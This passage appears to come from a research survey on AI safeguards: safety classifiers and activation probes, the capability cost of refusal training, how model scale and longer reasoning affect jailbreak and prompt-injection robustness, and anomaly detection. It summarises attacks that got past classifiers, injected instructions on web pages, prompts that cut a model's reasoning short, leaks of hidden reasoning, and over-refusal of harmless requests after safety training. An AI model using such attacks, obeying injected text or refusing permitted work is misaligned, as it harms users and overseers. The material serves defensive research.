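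A classifier of this kind can't raise the guarded model's capability, because it can only let an answer through or block it. Researchers therefore don't have to test for a rise, as they do after any method that changes the weights. If the classifiers block an extra 0.38% of requests, the share of requests that the model answers well can fall by at most 0.38 percentage points, and by less if some of the blocked requests were harmful. The 0.38% is an average over all users, and chemists and biologists are likely to have more of their requests blocked than people who want help with a cover letter.

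### A cheaper version with a probe

Further testing exposed weaknesses in classifiers that judge a prompt or an answer in isolation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Attacks that got past the old system tended to make the guarded model less capable, as Souly and colleagues had found for other jailbreaks. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. This loss of capability limits what an attacker gains, but the difference between the two results suggests that other attacks might reduce capability less.

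Reading the whole exchange made the classifier about 50% more expensive to run. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap first stage in front of it, which screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. This stage can raise many false alarms, since each one leads only to a second check and not to a refusal. In the final system, the first stage is a probe on the guarded model's own activations. At each token it computes

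probability of harm = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations from all layers, w and b are learned weights, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The guarded model has to compute the activations anyway. For a model with 27 billion weights, the probe adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

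Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to classify unfinished ones. A harmful exchange may begin innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. They also average its score over 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm.

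When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. The researchers ran this system for a month on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 5.5% of the traffic went to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

In their comparison, an attack is a serious breach if it gets a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

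| System | Classifier compute (last generation = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system uses 3.5% of the compute used by the previous generation of classifiers, not 3.5% of the compute used by the model they guard. If those earlier classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new ones would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, because the version in the comparison may have used a different amount of compute.

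The refusal rates of 0.38% and 0.05% are also not directly comparable, because the 0.38% comes from an earlier system measured on different traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the previous generation had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

The improvement in robustness is uncertain because serious breaches were so rare. Attackers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the last-generation system and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The two systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between tests. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a way to make the final system answer all eight questions in this much detail. This is fairly strong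 evidence of robustness because the attackers were people who could adapt their methods. But experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### How far a classifier depends on capability

An outside classifier doesn't change the guarded model's weights, but it is itself a fine-tuned language model. It has to understand a disguised request's meaning to recognise it, so a more capable starting model will probably make a better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues' results also suggest this. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped more attacks than one about a third its size. This compares only two models, so it can't show how quickly the benefit grows.

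Their probe may depend on capability in a different way, because it can use only what the guarded model represents. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the Haiku one, at almost no cost. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, partly because they made different mistakes. (The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which flatters the result, although equal weights did nearly as well for this pair.)

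This dependence doesn't affect the fixed-model test of the guarded model, but it matters when comparing two classifier methods. A company with a better base model may get a better classifier even if its safety method is no better, so a fair comparison would fine-tune both classifiers from the same model.

Like other safety research, research on classifiers can lead to wider use of AI systems. Sharma and colleagues say they want safeguards that allow wide deployment of models with advanced scientific capabilities.

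### The safety tax in reasoning models

A classifier covers only the subjects in its constitution, so developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. This training can weaken the reasoning ability of reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using two different datasets. DirectRefusal gives every question the same kind of short reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning.

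| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |

AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and the last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer. DirectRefusal made the model much safer but lowered its reasoning accuracy by 31 points, so it did worse on these tests than Qwen-32B did before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by seven points and halved the rate of harmful answers. Its ten-point drop on AIME is only three problems, because the test has 30, but accuracy also fell on the other two tests.

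The loss of accuracy may come from shortened reasoning rather than from learning to refuse. DirectRefusal also trains a model to cut its reasoning short, and a model that stops reasoning early will do badly at mathematics whatever the training examples were about. A useful control would train the same model on harmless questions with equally short reasoning and ordinary answers. If it lost as much accuracy, the cause would be the format of the data rather than the safety content.

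Huang and colleagues' results for two other models suggest that the trade-off between safety and capability varies by model. After training on SafeChain, LIMO lost eight points on GPQA, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only one point, or two questions out of 198, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and the researchers suspect that training a model on text similar to its own output reduces its capability less.

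### Attempts to reduce the tax

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea. Before safety training, they ask the target model to rewrite the reasoning and the answers of each example in its own words. They discard a rewrite if it runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, and use the original text in its place. The model then trains on the resulting mixture. These are their results with DirectRefusal, where safety is the average share of safe responses on three tests:

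| Model and training | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, no safety training | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Ordinary data | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Rewritten data | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| Rewritten data, QLoRA | 59.2% | 98.7% |
| s1.1-32B, no safety training | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| Ordinary data | 47.0% | 97.0% |
| Rewritten data | 60.1% | 93.9% |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost accuracy, but with full training both models still ended eight or nine points below where they started. In a further experiment with 600 training examples, reasoning accuracy was 29.0% when none were rewritten and 66.4% when all were, which supports the explanation. Rewriting may change the length and variety of the reasoning as well as its style, so the experiment doesn't show which of these matters.

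The only version to finish above its starting point used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that also compresses the model's original weights. The rise of 1.4 points comes almost entirely from GPQA, where the model got ten more of the 198 questions right. With so few questions, each model's GPQA score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this is weak evidence of better reasoning. The QLoRA model trained on ordinary data is also of little use as a comparison, because its scores on all three safety tests were identical to the untrained model's, which suggests that the training hardly changed it.

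Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which reasoning scores don't measure. Xie and colleagues gave the 7B model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It answered all of them before safety training, but only 49.8% after training on the ordinary DirectRefusal data. Training on just ten examples caused nearly as much over-refusal.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the training procedure instead of the data. It uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for recognising harmful requests, keeping both its reasoning and its answer free of harmful content, and making the two agree. The model is trained on mathematics, programming and general questions at the same time. Each training step calculates one gradient for safety and one for reasoning. A gradient lists how fast a loss would rise if each weight increased, and training moves the weights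 the opposite way.

The two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, which means that a step towards safety would make reasoning worse. In that case, the method replaces the safety gradient g_s with

g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / (g_r · g_r)] × g_r,

where g_r is the reasoning gradient. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_s = (3, −2) and g_r = (0, 1). The safety step would lower the first weight and raise the second, and raising the second would increase the reasoning loss. The inner product is −2, so the corrected gradient is (3, −2) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 0). Training now changes only the first weight for the sake of safety, and leaves the second to the reasoning gradient.

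Sun and colleagues' proof does not fully support their claim that this effectively eliminates the safety tax. A gradient describes the effect of very small steps, and real steps are larger, so their theorem allows a loss of reasoning performance that depends on the squares of the step sizes. The protection also applies only to the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

| Base model | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
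|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.94% | 47.39% | 30.98% | 82.66% |
| 7 billion weights | 65.50% | 64.82% | 44.03% | 92.80% |
| 14 billion weights | 73.35% | 73.84% | 65.80% | 94.28% |

Average capability across five tests changed little, and it rose for two of the three models. The 14-billion-parameter model's average would have fallen if it had solved one fewer AIME problem. Most of the smallest model's gain came from one programming test, on which its score rose from 65.24% to 71.95%. The method includes training on programming problems, so we can't attribute that gain to the safety part. Some individual scores fell even though the averages changed little. On a second programming test, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.76% to 33.73%. It scored 32.53% without the gradient correction, so the correction prevented only a small part of the loss on this test.

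The researchers also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its MMLU score fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. The full test has more than ten thousand questions, so if they used all of them, the fall is probably real. It is still much smaller than the loss Huang and colleagues measured.

Over-refusal was a larger problem. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.67% of harmless requests across three tests. Afterward it refused 47.67%, or 22.33% if the training also rewarded it for answering harmless requests. The safety scores in the main results match the version that refused 47.67%, so the capability score of 64.82% probably belongs to that version too. A developer who wanted the version with fewer refusals would need to measure its capability separately.

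## Checking whether larger models and longer reasoning bring robustness anyway

At present, developers improve their models mostly by training larger ones and letting them reason for longer before they answer. They would do this anyway, so whether the next generation of models will still need a given defence depends on how these changes affect robustness.

Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time against a developer's current model, and every tenfold increase in model size halves that rate. A defence that cuts the rate to 5% then lowers it as much as three tenfold increases would (40 to 20 to 10 to 5). The developer may still want the defence, because those increases are expensive and attackers are already targeting the current model. If size made no difference, larger models would still need the defence.

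### Why people expect opposite results

Some people expect AI systems to become robust without dedicated work because they see adversarial examples as a sign of incompetence. On this view, a classifier that labels a slightly altered cat as a truck hasn't learned what cats look like, and a system that understood images as well as a person does should be about as hard to fool. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the safety research non-profit FAR.AI, mainly argues the opposite but takes this view seriously, noting that pretraining makes image classifiers more robust and that even KataGo, a superhuman Go program, misjudges positions that require careful counting. If today's systems only imitate intelligence, truly intelligent systems may not share many of their weaknesses.

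The opposite expectation is that worst-case performance will keep lagging behind average performance. Ordinary training mostly removes errors that show up on typical data, while an attacker searches for the errors that remain. A model that fails on one input in a million will look perfect on an ordinary test, but an attacker who can search ten million inputs will probably find a failure. Average performance could therefore improve for years with little change in the worst case.

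FAR.AI's best evidence comes from Go. Its researchers trained an adversary with less than 14% of the compute used to train the Go program KataGo, and the adversary beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. They chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. These programs are built to withstand an opponent, and KataGo also searches ahead before it moves. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when it used up to 10 million search steps, far more than it needs for superhuman play.

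The essay concedes that more general systems might behave differently. It gives a 20% chance that someone solves adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that someone solves it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever does. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These are subjective probabilities from early 2023, before most of the experiments on language models.

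### The effect of size, with and without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from FAR.AI, later studied this question in language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They fine-tuned Pythia on six classification tasks and Qwen2.5 on four of them. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two answers, choosing the more harmless of two answers, and two simple comparisons of words or passwords.

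Each of their three attacks added a short string to the end of the text. One tried random tokens, GCG optimised the string using the model's gradients, and BEAST built it one token at a time without gradients. An attack counted as a success only if the model had classified the example correctly beforehand. This keeps capability out of the metric, because examples the model already got wrong can't add to its attack success rate.

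Without adversarial training, the benefit of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference in the word-length comparison. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

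Size did help consistently in one test, where Howe and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 chat models harmful questions and used attacks to try to overcome their refusals. But unlike the classifiers, those models had already been through safety training. The researchers think larger models learn more from each safety example, so this result may show the effect of size combined with a safety method, not of size alone.

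Their adversarial training worked in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, put these in a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took models of every size below 5%. Accuracy on clean examples usually held steady or improved, so there was little sign of the safety tax that adversarial training imposes on image classifiers. (This was accuracy on the task in question and says nothing about general capability.)

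Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall. Large models that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it. Size mattered more when the attack changed. After training against strings at the end of the text, large models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no model was reliably robust, whatever its size, though this compute-intensive test used only one random seed.

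This study offers a fairly clear comparison between scaling and adversarial training. On spam, a fifty-fold increase in size made models less robust, while adversarial training using 0.001% as much compute as pretraining cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. Scaling alone would not have made that training redundant.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

A defence that works against today's attackers may fail against attackers with more compute. Howe and colleagues therefore plotted how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against how much the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line of slope s means that

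compute needed by the attacker = constant × (defender's compute)^s.

Doubling the defender's compute multiplies the compute the attacker needs by 2^s, where s is the slope. If s were 0.5, the attacker would need 1.41 times as much, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would have about 41% more than necessary. The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so attackers gain when both sides double their compute. The slope was lower when the attack differed from those used in training.

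At any given amount of defensive training, attacking a larger model also takes more compute. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model with adversarial training would take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues offer this as a possibility, and it is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights.

### Longer reasoning in o1-preview and o1-mini

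Developers can also use more compute by letting the same model reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this improves robustness in OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and told the models nothing about the attacks. They only requested more reasoning, as a user might for a hard mathematics problem.

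Many of the tests had clear right answers. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage controlled by the attacker, who tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained injected instructions to output a particular word. Some attackers filled the prompt with examples of the behaviour they wanted, others used a language model to revise failed attempts, and some optimised the model's internal inputs, which an ordinary user can't do. In most of these settings, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Sometimes it rose first, probably because a model that barely reasons can't do the attacker's task either.

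The results were less clear on tasks with less clear rules. An attacking model with up to 25 tries could reliably get information relevant to a harmful request, however long the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, because the attacker usually removed the harmful intent from the question, and the developer's policy may allow the model to answer the reworded version. On altered images, longer reasoning improved accuracy, but the model still made many errors.

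OpenAI also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts per level, then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
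| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

People broke the model at every level of reasoning. The highest level roughly doubled the work this took, though with 20 successes per level, the difference between the top and bottom rows is only about two standard errors.

Longer reasoning also makes these models better at most other tasks, so in Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms the robustness comes with a large rise in general capability. It is therefore part of the ordinary progress that researchers should compare a defence with. If longer reasoning protects a model, safety training that shortens its reasoning, as one of the refusal datasets in the previous section did, might leave it more exposed to injected instructions.

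Zaremba and colleagues found an attack prompt that works by getting the model to reason less. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. They note that a developer could monitor for unusually short reasoning.

### When the attacker can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on twelve open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They held each model's reasoning to a fixed length, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting it off at the limit and making the model continue if it stopped early.

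Judged only on their final answers, the models generally behaved like OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. Its success rate at keeping a secret it was told to protect also rose, from around 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests. The first two tests included explicit instructions about what to ignore or protect, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helps a model notice and apply them.

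Then they scored the reasoning itself, as if the attacker could read it, and the trend reversed. For one 14-billion-weight model, robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% between the lowest and highest limits. Across the models, robustness on harmful requests dropped by 20 to 40 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens does so is at least

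1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real models may not have a constant minimum risk, since a model may be very unlikely to reveal anything once its reasoning reaches a refusal. But a longer transcript can't remove what has already appeared in it, so the direction of the effect follows almost entirely from the metric, and the experiments mainly show its size.

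How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone injecting instructions usually cares about the final output, so the fall from 90% to 20% is less alarming than it looks. But a secret or a set of dangerous instructions does harm as soon as the attacker can read it, even if it never appears in the final output.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully remove the problem. Some models call tools while they reason, so a bad intermediate step can have effects before the model answers. In a simulation of this, one model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Contestants in a public competition also got both o1 models to reveal their hidden reasoning, at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

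### Whether reasoning and robust training add up

Prompted by the weak results on images, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra compute at answering time adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. A model that can't make sense of an attacked image can't apply its instructions to it, however long it reasons. Adversarial training should therefore make reasoning at answering time more useful.

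The researchers compared three related models that answer questions about images. LLaVA had no adversarial training, FARE had a light version in its image encoder, and Delta2 had a heavy version throughout. A PGD attack changed the image to make each model give a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. In place of real reasoning, they repeated an instruction that contradicted the attacker's goal. The table shows the average number of steps the attack needed when it could change each pixel value by up to 64 out of 255, which is a very large limit.

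| Model | No instruction | Instruction repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

On LLaVA, the extra text alone adds 1.2 steps, and Delta2's robust training alone adds 19.2. Using both adds 57.0 steps. The separate gains sum to 20.4, so the other 36.6 steps come from the combination.

This is a problem for the differential safety gain, which relies on subtracting what capability would have brought and crediting the rest to the method. Here the gain from training is 19.2 steps for a model without the extra text and 55.8 steps for one with it. Both numbers are correct, and reporting only one means implicitly choosing how much compute the model will get in use. The method also changes the slope in the formula, which is the amount of safety that comes with added capability. A defence that looks modest today could become more valuable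 as models reason for longer, or it could become redundant. For o1, a defence against the injected arithmetic instructions might be redundant, since reasoning alone brought the success rate of those attacks close to zero.

The combination effect was weaker in a more realistic test. McDonald and colleagues asked the models to classify 200 attacked images, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points for LLaVA, 9.5 for FARE and 11.0 for Delta2. They report that only the last two gains were statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the gains differ from one another, and the gap between LLaVA and FARE is six images. Two much larger models (72 and 90 billion weights) without robust training gained 5.0 and 0.5 points from reasoning on attacked images, compared with 10.5 and 5.0 on clean ones, which suggests that size doesn't produce the effect. In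 a true reasoning model with 20 billion weights, thousands of tokens of reasoning added much robustness only after the researchers adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder.

Delta2's training also lowered its performance on clean images. It scored 62.0% without reasoning and 72.5% with it, while LLaVA scored 69.5% and 82.0%. Comparing Delta2 with reasoning to LLaVA without it would suggest a gain in capability, but at equal compute there is a safety tax of 7.5 points without reasoning and 9.5 with it. This is also not a strict fixed-model test, because Delta2's image encoder was retrained from scratch on different data.

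### Newer and larger models in practice

Controlled experiments use small models, so evidence about leading models comes mainly from attacks on released ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports on a month in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there were many exceptions, and the paper describes the correlation as limited. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. A curated set of the successful attacks got most agents to break their rules on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts, so none of these models was close to safe, even if capability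 does help.

Gray Swan's next competition focused on injected instructions that also left no trace in the agent's final answer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model. Success rates again correlated only weakly with capability. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and all three companies had models in the test. Most models ran with reasoning switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of three exceptions, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

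Larger models may sometimes be less robust to injected instructions, because a model has to be competent enough to carry them out. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tested different sizes of Qwen and found that usefulness and risk both rose sharply between the small and mid-sized models, with no steady trend over the whole range.

Robustness can also fall from one model version to the next. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Each model faced two types of automated attack, a search that revises its prompts after each reply and a single persuasive rewording. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful.

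| Model | Success, both attacks | Attempts that got any reply | Search, replies only | Persuasion, replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 56.1% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 76.4% | 12.1% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and failed most often. With 15,652 attempts per model, chance can't explain the gap between it and Fable 5, but other differences might. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, and has not rerun Fable 5 with it. The models also differed in how often they returned nothing. Among attempts that got a reply, the search did about equally well against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so much of Fable 5's advantage against the search came from not replying. Excluding attempts without a reply is an imperfect correction, because the three models did not reply to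 the same requests, but the models still differ clearly under persuasion after it.

Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 ranks higher depends on the judges. Opus 4.8 does worst if one or two votes are enough. Fable 5 does best under every voting rule. Nobody has checked the verdicts against human judgement on a large scale.

The comparison shows that a newer version of a model is not necessarily more robust. It doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because developers also change the safety training and outside safeguards between versions, and an empty reply may come from a filter rather than the model. We therefore can't tell whether the same safeguards would have worked better or worse on a more capable model.

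Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven open models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 250 prompts each. They conclude that size does not predict robustness, but attacks tended to succeed less often on the larger models (correlation −0.64). The p-value was 0.12, and with only seven models the study could have reliably detected only a very strong relationship.

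The result also depends on what counts as harm. Niloy and Rahaman included answers that a judge model rated only partly harmful. If we count only the answers rated fully harmful, their figures give a correlation of about +0.32 between model size and harm, so larger models look slightly worse. The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models tested, and its ratings were not validated against human labels.

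### Testing a new defence at several sizes

A developer can improve this check by testing several model sizes from one family, all trained with the same recipe, each with and without the defence and at both a low and a high limit on reasoning. Every version should face an adaptive attacker with the same number of attempts.

The developer then has to decide how to compare the results. Suppose attack success at three increasing model sizes is 40%, 20% and 10% without the defence, and 10%, 5% and 2.5% with it. If attempts are independent, the defence makes an attacker need four times as many tries per success at every size. The averages are 2.5, 5 and 10 tries without the defence, and 10, 20 and 40 with it. In percentage points, however, the benefit shrinks from 30 to 7.5, which makes the defence seem increasingly redundant as models grow.

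## Detecting anomalous inputs without a more accurate classifier

Many anomaly detectors use a classifier that has already been trained. They score how unfamiliar each input looks without changing the classifier's answers, so they can't affect its clean accuracy. But they may work much better with a more accurate classifier, in which case most progress in detection would come from ordinary capability research.

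### AUROC and the false positive rate

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, where higher means less familiar. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The false positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of ordinary inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalies. (Some papers swap the roles and report the share of anomalies that get through when 95% of ordinary inputs do.)

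Suppose four anomalies score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five ordinary inputs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The anomalies at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five ordinary inputs, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so AUROC is 85%. Catching at least 95% of four anomalies means catching all four, which requires a threshold of 0.3 or lower. Two of the five ordinary inputs score above 0.3, so FPR95 is 40%. A single hard anomaly can therefore result in a poor FPR95 even when AUROC is good.

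### Scores from an unchanged classifier

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits z into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)].

The standard baseline treats an input as unfamiliar when its largest softmax probability is low. The energy score uses the logits directly:

energy = −log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)],

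and treats an input as unfamiliar when its energy is high. These are the results for three inputs to an invented classifier with three classes:

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5 | 98.7% | −10.01 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 98.7% | −5.01 |
| 10, 10, 5 | 49.8% | −10.70 |

The first two inputs get identical probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Energy also depends on their size, so it rates the second input as less familiar. This is useful because images of unseen classes tend to produce weaker activations inside the network, as Vaze, Han and colleagues point out in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021). The third input gets similarly high logits for two familiar classes, such as two similar breeds of dog. It is the most unusual of the three inputs by softmax score but the least unusual by energy.

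Other scores use the features, meaning the list of activations h just before the last layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far h lies from the nearest class average:

distance = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average feature list for class c and Σ describes how features normally vary within a class. If one feature usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, and the two vary independently, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the distance in the first case and 25 in the second. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from h to the k-th closest one.

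Activation clipping (ReAct) caps unusually large activations before the energy is computed. With a cap of 1, features of 0.4, 0.9 and 6.0 become 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0. An anomaly can produce a few very strong activations, which lead to large logits and make it look like a normal input. The cap limits this effect. The system can still classify the input using the unclipped features.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares about 40 detection methods using the same data and code. It separates near anomalies, which resemble the training classes, from far ones. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near anomalies are photographs of other kinds of object, and the far ones are mostly digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, which already has 1,000 varied classes, the researchers grouped the test sets by how hard the anomalies were to detect, so "near" there partly means "hard". The table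 gives AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Activation clipping | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |

Every row uses the same trained classifiers for a given dataset, so accuracy is always 95.06% on CIFAR-10 and 76.18% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, activation clipping raised detection of far anomalies by 8.5 points over softmax with no change in capability, which makes it a clear example of Hendrycks and Mazeika's model B. Detection of near anomalies rose by only 1.4 points. No score is best on every test. The nearest-neighbour score is best on CIFAR-10 but does worse than softmax on near ImageNet anomalies, where the Mahalanobis score is only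 slightly better than guessing.

Nearest-neighbour detection needs memory to store features, and Zhang and colleagues warn that storing them may expose private training data. They also found that some detectors made inference many times slower. A good AUROC doesn't show that a detector is robust, since attackers can easily fool existing detectors with inputs designed to do so.

### Training with real or synthetic outliers

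Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be unsure about images that belong to none of their classes. Outlier Exposure adds a second term to the ordinary training loss:

loss = average over training images of [−log p(y)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) × (log p(1) + … + log p(K))].

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label y. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the second term is 2.30 when the probabilities are equal and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. The researchers set λ to 0.5 for images. They fine-tuned most of the trained classifiers for ten more passes through the data, using varied photographs from the web as outliers. They then used the softmax score to test the classifiers on other kinds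 of anomaly.

| Training images | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
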